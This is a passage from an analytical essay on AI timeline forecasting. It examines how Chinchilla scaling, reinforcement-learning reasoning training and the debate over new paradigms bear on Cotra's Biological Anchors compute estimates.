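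According to the equation, a model with 440 billion parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on seven times as much data. That would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundredth of the original compute. Training the larger model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about 10³¹ FLOP, or 600 times the original compute.

The saving is the relevant figure for a developer who wants a particular level of performance. Cotra's model instead fixes the number of parameters, because she derives it from the brain's computation. A finding that smaller networks should train on more data therefore raises the compute requirement in her model, even though it helps developers.

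A forecaster could therefore count Chinchilla both as an increase in the 2020 data requirement and as part of the trend that lowers the requirement after 2020. These adjustments have opposite signs but needn't cancel. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute developers save by following Chinchilla's advice instead of Kaplan's. The factor is about 7 at 10²³ FLOP, 18 at 10²⁴, and about two million at the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴, although developers would notice the problem with Kaplan's advice before reaching that scale.

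The formula also relies on the constants in Hoffmann's equation, which Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* disputes. The paper found that these constants conflict with Hoffmann's other results and with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the original equation implies more than 600 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated new constants that agree with the 20-token rule, so the rule is a better guide than the original equation. However, no one has tested either anywhere near this scale.

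Under Cotra's definitions, the saving from Chinchilla belongs in the 2020 requirement, because Hoffmann and co-authors published their results within the two to five years of design work that her baseline allows. A forecaster with a 2020 base should therefore not count it as later progress, and should ask only whether the original requirement needs correcting.

### Should the 2020 requirement be higher?

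The size of the correction depends on which of the report's figures the forecaster compares with the 20-token rule. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the report's median scaling law for language models gives about 10¹³ data points. Its estimates of training compute centre on about 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon, which implies 10¹⁴ data points at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The values in Cotra's video-game example (K = 1,700 and α = 0.8) give 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

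| Source of the report's figure | Data points | Increase under the 20-token rule | Delay to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median scaling law for language models | 10¹³ | 600× | 6.5 years |
| Central estimate of training compute | 10¹⁴ | 60× | 4 years |
| K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9× | 2 years |

The delays are calculated by assuming that the affordable training run grows 1.9-fold a year and that the compute requirement halves every two years. The 600-fold figure is the largest, but it starts from the lowest of the three estimates.

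All three comparisons treat one token as one data point. In Cotra's formula, however, a data point on the short-horizon anchor lasts at least one subjective second, which is about three or four words. With 10¹³ data points of one second each, the formula gives 10²⁹ FLOP. Training the same model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10³¹ FLOP, so compute increases about 100-fold, not 600-fold. The increase is smaller because the formula uses about 33 FLOP per parameter for each data point, while training a transformer uses six per parameter for each token.

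The new total also equals the short-horizon anchor's existing median, because that anchor covers horizons of up to 17 minutes and its median already includes more computation per data point than next-word prediction needs. Chinchilla therefore gives no reason to raise the anchor for a brain-sized transformer trained only to predict text.

For longer horizons, applying the rule means assuming that a model needs 20 complete episodes, each lasting hours or months, for every parameter. Hoffmann and co-authors measured next-word prediction, so their results are weak evidence of how many long episodes a model would need. They also measured how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, not the least data that would make a model of a given size transformative.

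Chinchilla also affects the estimate of model size, which Cotra based partly on comparisons between the models of 2020 and animals. If those models had too little training data, they were less capable than networks of their size could have been, and a smaller network than she assumed might be enough. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so reducing the model's size by a factor of 3 would cancel a ninefold increase in data, and a factor of about 24 would cancel a 600-fold increase. Both reductions stay within Cotra's range for model size.

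The best-supported correction is to move the central value of α from 0.8 towards 1 and reconsider K and the number of parameters at the same time. Chinchilla found evidence that models need more data and can be smaller, so raising the data requirement 600-fold without changing the model's size would ignore the second finding.

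## Where does reasoning training fall?

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI released the first prominent model trained this way, o1, in September 2024. Cotra had described several parts of the method in 2020, but Ho and colleagues considered such models a paradigm shift.

### How it works

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which can write plausible but often incorrect solutions to many problems. They give it a problem whose solution a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with unit tests (small programs that test whether code behaves correctly). The model then attempts the problem several times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used eight attempts per problem in one set of experiments.

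A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to grade the steps leading to the answer, so developers can run this process on a large scale.

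The method only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 8%. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is below 1%, so nearly all sets of eight attempts contain no correct solution to reinforce.

Longer reasoning also lets the model use more compute per answer. A network of a given size does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do more computation only by writing more tokens. It can also read its earlier steps and build on them. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and that switching on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

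### As an existing method

When Cotra wrote her report, companies already offered code-completion tools built on language models. She suggested improving them with short-horizon reinforcement learning. The reward would come from a model trained on signals such as whether the code ran without errors and passed unit tests, and what human reviewers thought of it. She added that the model might write some of the tests itself.

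She also described a way for a model to learn long reasoning from short steps. Researchers would train the model to perform the brief steps people take when they think in words, then chain many of these steps to reach a complex decision. They would then train the model to produce the result of this slow process directly. She compared this to Expert Iteration, an existing algorithm, and to the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

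These sketches come close to reasoning training, although her code example uses a learned reward model, whereas developers now often use the result of the check itself as the reward. The timing is also compatible with her baseline, which allows for design work until some point between 2022 and 2025. If that period runs to 2025, it includes o1. A forecaster who thinks the anchors already cover reasoning training should leave the 2020 requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged.

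However, Cotra didn't assume these techniques would work and gave the short-horizon anchor only 20% of the weight. Even if the method belongs in the baseline, its success is evidence about which anchor is right.

### As an efficiency gain

Developers had been improving models after pretraining for years before o1. Davidson and colleagues compared such enhancements in 2023 and found that the compute-equivalent gain from the same enhancement could be very large on one task and absent on another, as with InstructGPT. Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning training.

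Its researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of ordinary language models. They used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across the science and mathematics benchmarks they examined, this ratio ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

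The estimate relies on several guesses. Developers don't disclose which model they started from, and Epoch AI had enough data for only two companies' models. The curves also mix models trained with different pretraining algorithms. If newer models score higher partly because of better algorithms, the curves overstate the effect of compute alone and understate the gain from reasoning.

Epoch AI considers the gain from reasoning training plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with estimates that the transformer's gain was 60-fold to 350-fold, although those estimates are based on how well a model predicts text, and benchmark scores can behave quite differently.

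At the same running cost, a tenfold gain in performance also amounts to less than a tenfold reduction in training compute. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to thinking for longer. Because gains multiply, each half is a factor of about 3.2. The training half also includes some effect of longer answers, since the model wrote more than its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

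Whether to include the second half is a matter of definition. Shah raised reasoning training as a problem for the MIRI estimate of 60× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author replied that this was like complaining that later models use transformers, which is simply algorithmic progress, but accepted that reasoning models may be different because they can use extra compute when answering in place of compute in training.

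The gain also varies with the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times higher on a mock mathematics competition than on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing for an early version of o1.

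The most likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story. Companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming. Neither explanation accounts for why reasoning models outperform GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model known for its writing, on a test of creative open-ended answers.

Nobody has measured how much reasoning training helps on transformative tasks, which is the gain that matters for Cotra's model. If a transformative model needs several separate abilities and one of them gains nothing from reasoning training, a tenfold gain on the others may not reduce the total compute requirement by much. Benchmarks probably overstate the gain on transformative tasks, since they consist mostly of questions whose answers are easy to check.

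### As a change in horizon or running cost

Reasoning training gives one reward for a whole solution, so feedback comes much more slowly than in pretraining. Cotra's conversion of GPT-3's training data into reading time implies about three tokens per subjective second. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues capped training attempts at 8,192 tokens, or about 46 subjective minutes at that rate. An attempt of that length falls within the medium-horizon range, which starts at 17 minutes.

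But these long attempts are a small part of training. Suppose a model pretrains on 10 trillion tokens and then uses 20% as much compute for reasoning training, with the same compute per token. That is enough for 2 trillion tokens, or about 240 million attempts of maximum length. For every such attempt, the model makes about 41,000 next-token predictions in pretraining. The medium-horizon anchor instead assumes that every data point needed to train a brain-sized model lasts minutes, hours or days.

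Cotra had heard two opposing views on such mixtures. The first is that a model learns most of the useful concepts by predicting what comes next, and then needs very little training on longer tasks. The second is that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must consist of long tasks, which would account for most of the training compute. She had started out more sympathetic to the second view but ended up very uncertain. The early reasoning models support the first, at least for mathematics and programming.

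An Epoch AI researcher reached a similar conclusion before o1 appeared. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that applying a task's full horizon to all of its training data overestimates the compute required, because developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. It suggests splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, but the researcher had not tested this and thought horizons were hard to measure. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher leaned towards giving shorter horizons more weight.

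This evidence doesn't settle the horizon for transformative AI. If the missing skills take months to judge, such as running a research project, we can infer little about the compute needed to train them from the small amount needed for success on competition problems.

Longer thinking also raises running costs, which don't appear in Cotra's rule. She fixed the model's computation per subjective second at about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Writing more tokens doesn't change that figure, but each answer takes more subjective time. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a subjective hour costs $360, so an answer that takes 20 hours of thought costs $7,200. If prices halve every 2.5 years from 2020, it would cost about $450 by 2030 and $7 by 2045. Running costs could therefore delay the use of an early transformative model, but they become unimportant later.

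Developers could also use a smaller network and have it think for longer. If a network one-twentieth the size could match the original by writing 20 times as many tokens, the compute needed to run it would stay about the same. Each training example would take a twentieth of the compute, and with the scaling exponent at 0.8 the smaller network would need about one-eleventh as many examples, so training compute would fall by a factor of about 220. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning compute, cites a 2024 paper whose title claims that extra compute at answer time can be more effective than extra parameters. How far developers could shrink a brain-sized model this way is unknown.

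The choice of entry strongly affects the forecast. The table below assumes, as before, that the affordable training run grows 1.9-fold a year and the requirement halves every two years.

| How the forecaster enters reasoning training | What changes in the model | Reduction in training compute | Forecast moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method, anchor weights unchanged | Nothing | None | 0 years |
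| Efficiency gain, training half only | Algorithmic progress | 3× | 1.2 years |
| Efficiency gain, including longer thinking | Algorithmic progress | 10× | 2.3 years |
| Network 20 times smaller that thinks for longer | Model size | 220× | 5.5 years |
| Short horizon replaces medium horizon | Horizon length | 3,000× | 8 years |

The last row is an upper estimate because it moves all the weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor. Moving only part of the weight gives a smaller change. The entries also overlap, so a forecaster who shortens the horizon because reasoning training works would count the same method twice by also adding its tenfold gain to the yearly trend.

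### Does it add abilities?

The remaining option is to treat reasoning training as a new paradigm, meaning a change that amounts to more than doing what existing methods do with less compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, it falls short of one. The dispute is partly about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it acquired in pretraining.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

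**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5%, a pass@256 of 72% and a pass@1024 of 99%. A model can therefore score low on the first attempt even if it already has the ability.

One study compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, and ran similar comparisons on code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

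For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 0.5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 80% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 0.5% to 40%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Of the 25 hardest questions that the base model answered correctly on one benchmark, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The pattern also held for code, where passing every unit test by chance is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence that the base model would probably have written the trained model's solutions anyway, because they analysed attempts at only two problems.

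By contrast, a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its own base model at every k that Yue and colleagues showed. They conclude that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach a model new patterns of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning remained bounded by the base model. Their result suggests that pretraining would still set the limit for the first transformative model, which will have no stronger model to learn from.

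Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their results, and later work disputes their conclusion. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly contradicts it. Training on a curriculum, a sequence of progressively harder problems, could help with problems that a model never solves at first. *IsoCompute Playbook* also cites a paper claiming that prolonged training expands the boundaries of reasoning. The results from Yue and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the training methods of early 2025 than about a permanent limit.

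The distinction between adding and eliciting abilities also becomes less useful on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. The model completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the base model would need about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts per success. It could still write a correct solution, but even at one FLOP per attempt, finding one would take more compute than the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

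Instead of using reasoning training or repeated sampling, developers could pretrain a larger model that makes fewer mistakes per step. This is the alternative that matters under the reachability rule, and Epoch AI's tenfold estimate suggests that a larger model would have worked on the benchmarks they studied. But Epoch AI warns that very large gains may be "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than current ones. Cotra assumes in her 2020 requirement that the data is available, so a shortage of text would not make reasoning training a new paradigm in her model, although it might be one in practice.

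### How it scales

A forecaster who includes reasoning training also needs to know what happens as developers spend more on it. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, gives their equation:

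**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)**

R is the average reward, which for a right-or-wrong check is the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is R before training, and A is the ceiling on R. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly R approaches the ceiling.

For example, let R₀ be 20%, A be 60%, B be 1 and M be 1,000 processor-hours. The model succeeds on 40% of attempts after 1,000 hours, 56% after 9,000 and 59.6% after 99,000. Halving M halves the compute needed to reach each level of performance. Raising A to 70% lets the model reach 65% after 9,000 hours, which no amount of compute would have achieved before. A single improvement to reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the compute needed to reach one target and also make a previously unreachable target possible.

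The curves predicted performance well over the range that Khatri and colleagues tested. When they extended training of a model with 8 billion parameters to 100,000 processor-hours, its performance closely followed the extrapolated curve. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, but this comparison excludes the extra compute used to pretrain the larger model. Larger models and models that could write longer solutions also had higher performance ceilings.

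A success rate can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is unavoidable and doesn't prove that the model has stopped gaining abilities. But if the ceiling depends on model size, more reinforcement learning can't fully replace pretraining. That is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding and supports Cotra's decision to base her estimate on model size.

Together, the results favour treating reasoning training as an extension of existing methods. The use of compute at answer time fits her model worst, because her rule gives each trained model a single level of performance, whereas a reasoning model's performance also depends on how long it reasons before answering.

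### The acceleration after 2024

AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. Index data to September 2026 still show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

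METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar change with a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024 and puts it at 40%.

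METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten concludes from METR's results that a horizon of seconds is no longer a plausible requirement for transformative AI. This doesn't follow, because a model trained mostly to predict the next token might still complete tasks that take people hours.

METR suggested that reinforcement learning could explain the faster growth. In a passage quoted in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, METR noted that developers had begun rewarding models for completing tasks that require many actions. METR thought this would probably speed up the trend, but that the gains could also be a "one-time boost" from easy improvements. AI Futures Project offers another explanation, that models may be learning general skills such as planning and organisation, which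 would make each further doubling easier even without a change in training method.

The timing of the speedup isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the release of o1, although that date is an uncertain estimate. Developers were also improving their data, distilling stronger models and spending more on training. Many benchmarks consist of problems with checkable answers, so the index may overstate how much progress sped up in other kinds of work.

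OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes larger training runs a less likely explanation for some of the later gains. Edelman, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, attribute the decrease to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. They expected GPT-6 to reverse it. The comparison shows that a newer flagship model doesn't always need a larger training run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because post-training covers more than that and GPT-5 also benefited from other advances in the intervening months.

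Comparing tasks, or versions of one model, gives better evidence of cause. Reasoning models gained most in mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with extended thinking on than off. These results show that reasoning training improves performance, but not that it accounts for the whole acceleration.

A rough calculation suggests that reasoning training could account for much of the index's faster rise. Suppose that the earlier rise of 8 points a year came from effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, the recent estimate. A single tenfold gain from the first reasoning models would then be worth about 8 points. Between September 2024 and September 2026, the index rose about 12 points more than it would have at the old rate, so that gain would explain about two-thirds of the excess. A hundredfold gain, the top of Epoch AI's range, would explain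 all of it.

If that gain happened only once, progress on the index should eventually slow to something like its old rate. It had not done so by September 2026, which suggests that developers were still finding large gains from reasoning training or that something else was contributing. METR's data can't yet help decide between these explanations, because since May 2026 METR has considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

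## Could new methods make compute forecasts uninformative?

A forecaster can enter reasoning training as a tenfold saving, a smaller network or a shorter horizon, but the calculation still starts from the compute that 2020 methods would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this starting point has almost no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the objection as an imaginary dialogue between himself and several generations of forecasters. It discusses artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, but the argument applies equally to transformative AI.

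### Computing power and knowledge

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. The last two can be written as one expression:

**Compute needed in year t = f(K(t))**

K(t) is what researchers know in year t, and f converts that knowledge into a compute requirement. Forecasters can extrapolate hardware trends, but Yudkowsky considers K very hard to measure and f almost entirely unknown. He is confident only that the requirement falls as knowledge accumulates. Cotra's rule replaces the whole expression with a starting value and a capped halving time.

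Her starting value comes mainly from the brain, which Yudkowsky regards as a single data point about a very different kind of design. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their energy use only because we know less about how brains compute.

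Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky presents this as a failed prediction of human-level AI, although Moravec's book is less definite. In it, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, but thought $1,000 personal computers would take until 2030.

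Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind but left out the compute needed to train one. In 1988, a typical chess program searched through possible moves and needed little or no training, so he had no reason to expect training to take millions of times more compute than running the finished program. Cotra's estimate includes training, but Yudkowsky thinks the next method could have compute requirements that she had no reason to include either.

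He therefore expects developers to take "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than carry out Cotra's training run more cheaply each year. If a large part of the first transformative system isn't a neural network, her parameter count and horizon length may not describe anything in it.

Scott Alexander's review of the debate, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), quotes Karnofsky's answer to the energy comparison. Karnofsky would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved systematically with power use, systems using as much power as an insect had roughly insect-like abilities, and no better measure were available. He thinks compute meets conditions like these. This is a good reason to use compute to track progress with existing methods, but it doesn't show how much compute a different method would need.

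### A test on past inventions

In Cotra's model, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky argues that, if this rate applied to earlier advances, researchers could match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using pre-2017 methods and only about twice the compute. They could also match AlphaGo using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times its compute. He considers both implausible.

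Later measurements support him on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues' curves show a gap of about 91-fold between LSTMs and the first transformers. But that gap is still finite, and a halving time can be right on average even if most of the progress comes in a few jumps.

Go is a better example of a result that old methods might never reach. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and larger networks often performed no better. A prize-winning entry in a 2007 Netflix competition to predict film ratings averaged the output of 107 models. According to Yudkowsky, researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results.

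In chess, the importance of better algorithms relative to better hardware depends on the target level of play. *Biological Anchors* quotes a comment in which Paul Christiano estimates that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But he thinks software mattered far more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms basically couldn't reach it with more compute.

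Mark Xu, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggests how compute forecasts might stay informative in such cases. In his account, each algorithm improves with compute over a limited range, and new algorithms mainly extend that range. If researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have enough compute to use it, performance keeps rising with compute even though each method eventually stalls. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the essay, gives a reason to expect such timely discoveries: more compute allows more experiments and makes algorithms that need a lot of it more attractive.

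Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, questioned why the relationship between compute and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms. Even if it does, that gives limited support to Cotra's estimates, because she derived most of her compute requirement from the amount of data a brain-sized neural network would need. If another kind of system replaces such networks, progress might continue at the same rate, but her derivation would no longer apply.

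### Several routes to an early date

Yudkowsky also makes a separate claim, that Cotra's dates are too late. In his dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy points out that the two claims are in tension, because if nobody knows whether existing methods can work at all, the estimate could be too low as easily as too high. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then restates his view as two separate opinions, that the biological estimate provides very little information about the arrival date and that his own model gives an earlier date.

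Astral Codex Ten reads his case for an earlier date as an argument from multiple routes. Deep learning might succeed sooner than Cotra expects. If it would otherwise take until the 2050s, researchers have decades to find something better, and strong commercial reasons to look. Suppose existing methods have a probability p of producing transformative AI by 2040 and undiscovered methods have a probability q. If the two are independent, the combined probability is:

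**1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)**

With p at 30% and q at 20%, the result is 44%. Adding a route can't lower the probability if p stays the same. But someone who accepts Yudkowsky's doubts about existing methods may also have to lower p. If p falls to 10% and q stays at 20%, the combined probability is 28%, slightly below the original 30% from existing methods alone. Uncertainty about methods therefore doesn't favour early dates by itself. The argument also requires separate evidence that q is fairly high.

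Yudkowsky thinks that in 1960, the least compute-intensive known way to build a mind might have been to rerun evolution, at about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent then brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to the computation in a single brain, and he expects further discoveries to continue in that direction. However, he presents this as a slightly better way to make a mistaken kind of estimate and doesn't recommend using it to predict a date.

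*Biological Anchors* calls it a "pretty strong response" that the next method might instead need more compute than deep learning, as deep learning needed more than Moravec expected, or that the necessary insight might take decades. This is compatible with the argument that new methods lower compute requirements. If researchers already have a method that works, a new discovery can't raise the compute required. Moravec's estimate had to rise because nobody had shown that the method he assumed would work. The direction of the error in Cotra's forecast therefore depends on whether 2020 methods could produce transformative AI.

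Karnofsky considers dramatically new approaches a distinct possibility but objects to Yudkowsky's confidence that one will dominate by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He thinks methods may have changed more often in earlier periods because the field was making less progress.

Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), tries to put a number on the wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. The probability that it ends within the next x years is:

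**x / (t + x)**

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that developers already have enough computing power to scale up a new method quickly, so the five-year delay between the transformer and ChatGPT might not recur.

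The estimate depends heavily on which past advance the forecaster chooses. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. Starting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early form of neural network, puts the 25% point about 20 years away, while starting from reasoning models puts it eight months away. An advance as important as the transformer might also fail to supply whatever existing methods lack. The calculation is a reasonable answer to the claim that needing a new paradigm guarantees a long wait, but it is weak evidence for any particular date.

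### The forecast as a bound

Karnofsky's main reply to Yudkowsky is that Cotra's report is more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If existing methods would work with enough compute, transformative AI should arrive by about the time someone can afford that compute, leaving aside obstacles such as a shortage of data. A cheaper method could only bring the date forward:

**Arrival date = the earlier of (date with existing methods, date with a new method)**

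On this reading, Yudkowsky's less compute-intensive methods don't undermine the forecast. Karnofsky also accepts that someone with independent reasons to expect an early date needn't shift their estimate towards 2050 because of Cotra's report.

The reply works for any invention that lowers a finite requirement, even if the new system has no parameters or horizon, because the bound depends only on the older method remaining available. But if existing methods fail at every scale, the first date in the formula never comes, and the arrival date depends entirely on when, or whether, researchers find a new method.

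Cotra's 10% residual covers this case, so the strength of the bound depends on whether 10% is right. Her forecast gives a 47% chance that training becomes affordable by 2050. If the residual rises to 50% and the anchors' weights shrink in proportion, that chance falls to 26%. Yudkowsky thought the architecture Cotra described probably couldn't produce human-level intelligence at all. But he was mostly discussing the exact GPT design with current training techniques, while Cotra's baseline includes anything researchers could develop within a few years, so his doubt doesn't directly imply a residual above 50%.

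A forecaster could add a chance of new methods to the 26%. Alexander's formula, with the transformer as the reference, gives a 73% chance of a comparable advance between 2026 and 2050. If any such advance immediately made training affordable, the forecast would rise by 36 percentage points to about 62%. With the 1967 perceptron as the reference, it would rise by 14 points to about 41%. More than half of the 62% comes from a guess about the pace of research that the compute calculation does not support.

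A strict bound would also leave out improvements researchers had not yet made in 2020. Cotra's 47% assumes that incremental progress continues until it reaches her caps, so it is a bound only for people who accept that trend. Very high requirements also provide little information. Knowing that 10⁴³ FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution doesn't show whether another method could succeed with 10³⁰, because savings that large usually come from a different kind of algorithm.

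Cotra's *Biological Anchors* was meant to do more than set a bound. She saw reasons to treat the cost of a single large training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, so she compromised by using it as a central estimate. In his reply, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of her work, which leaves the 2050 median open to Yudkowsky's criticism.

### Ships the size of the moon

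Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with a Victorian scientist predicting when people will build ships that can travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and decides that a ship as large as the moon could do the same. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths had been doubling roughly every 18 years. Alexander takes the moon's diameter as 350 kilometres, which he admits is wrong by a factor of ten. Ship length would have to double 10.8 times, a 1,750-fold increase, to match that diameter, so the scientist would predict spaceships in 2052.

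The scientist extrapolated a quantity that was easy to measure, but the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to build a suitable rocket. Similarly, developers could have plenty of compute and still not know how to make a machine think.

Alexander then gives a possible defence of Cotra. With enough compute, someone with no understanding of intelligence could rerun evolution, and a Go program could search every possible game. Someone with infinite compute could use AIXI, a theoretical design that is guaranteed to perform extremely well but is impossible to run in practice. On this view, a new idea reduces the compute needed to do something that was already possible in principle, so it counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model already includes.

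He then shows the weakness of this defence by letting the Victorian scientist use it too. The scientist could say that people can already reach space by standing a long enough ship on its end and climbing it, and that rockets just do this more efficiently.

If unlimited resources are allowed, the claim that every invention is an efficiency gain is unfalsifiable and gives no reason to expect steady progress. The reachability rule needs an upper limit on compute, and that limit also makes the claim testable, at least in principle. Researchers could find that an old method stops improving below the limit, as Christiano believes happened in chess, and then they could not describe the new method as an efficiency gain within that range.

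If a forecast commits to a particular rate, evidence can also count against it before transformative AI arrives. Cotra predicted that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, and measurements of existing systems can at least challenge that. The shipbuilding forecast would fail a more basic test because longer ships do not travel any higher, whereas larger training runs have repeatedly produced more capable models. Compute is therefore a much better predictor than ship length, although progress could still stop before the target.

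### The verdict in 2026

By 2026, a retrospective in Astral Codex Ten had concluded that Cotra's way of measuring progress had held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Improvements still looked like multiples of effective compute, and scaling laws had mostly held. The retrospective identifies two changes of trend. Around 2010, training compute began to grow faster, which Cotra had already included. In 2024, models began to use much more compute while answering. Alexander judges this second change too small to be the paradigm shift he understood Yudkowsky to predict.

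He thinks the main error was the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. It was one reason Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030 for transformative AI. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but it hasn't been confirmed, because transformative AI has not arrived.

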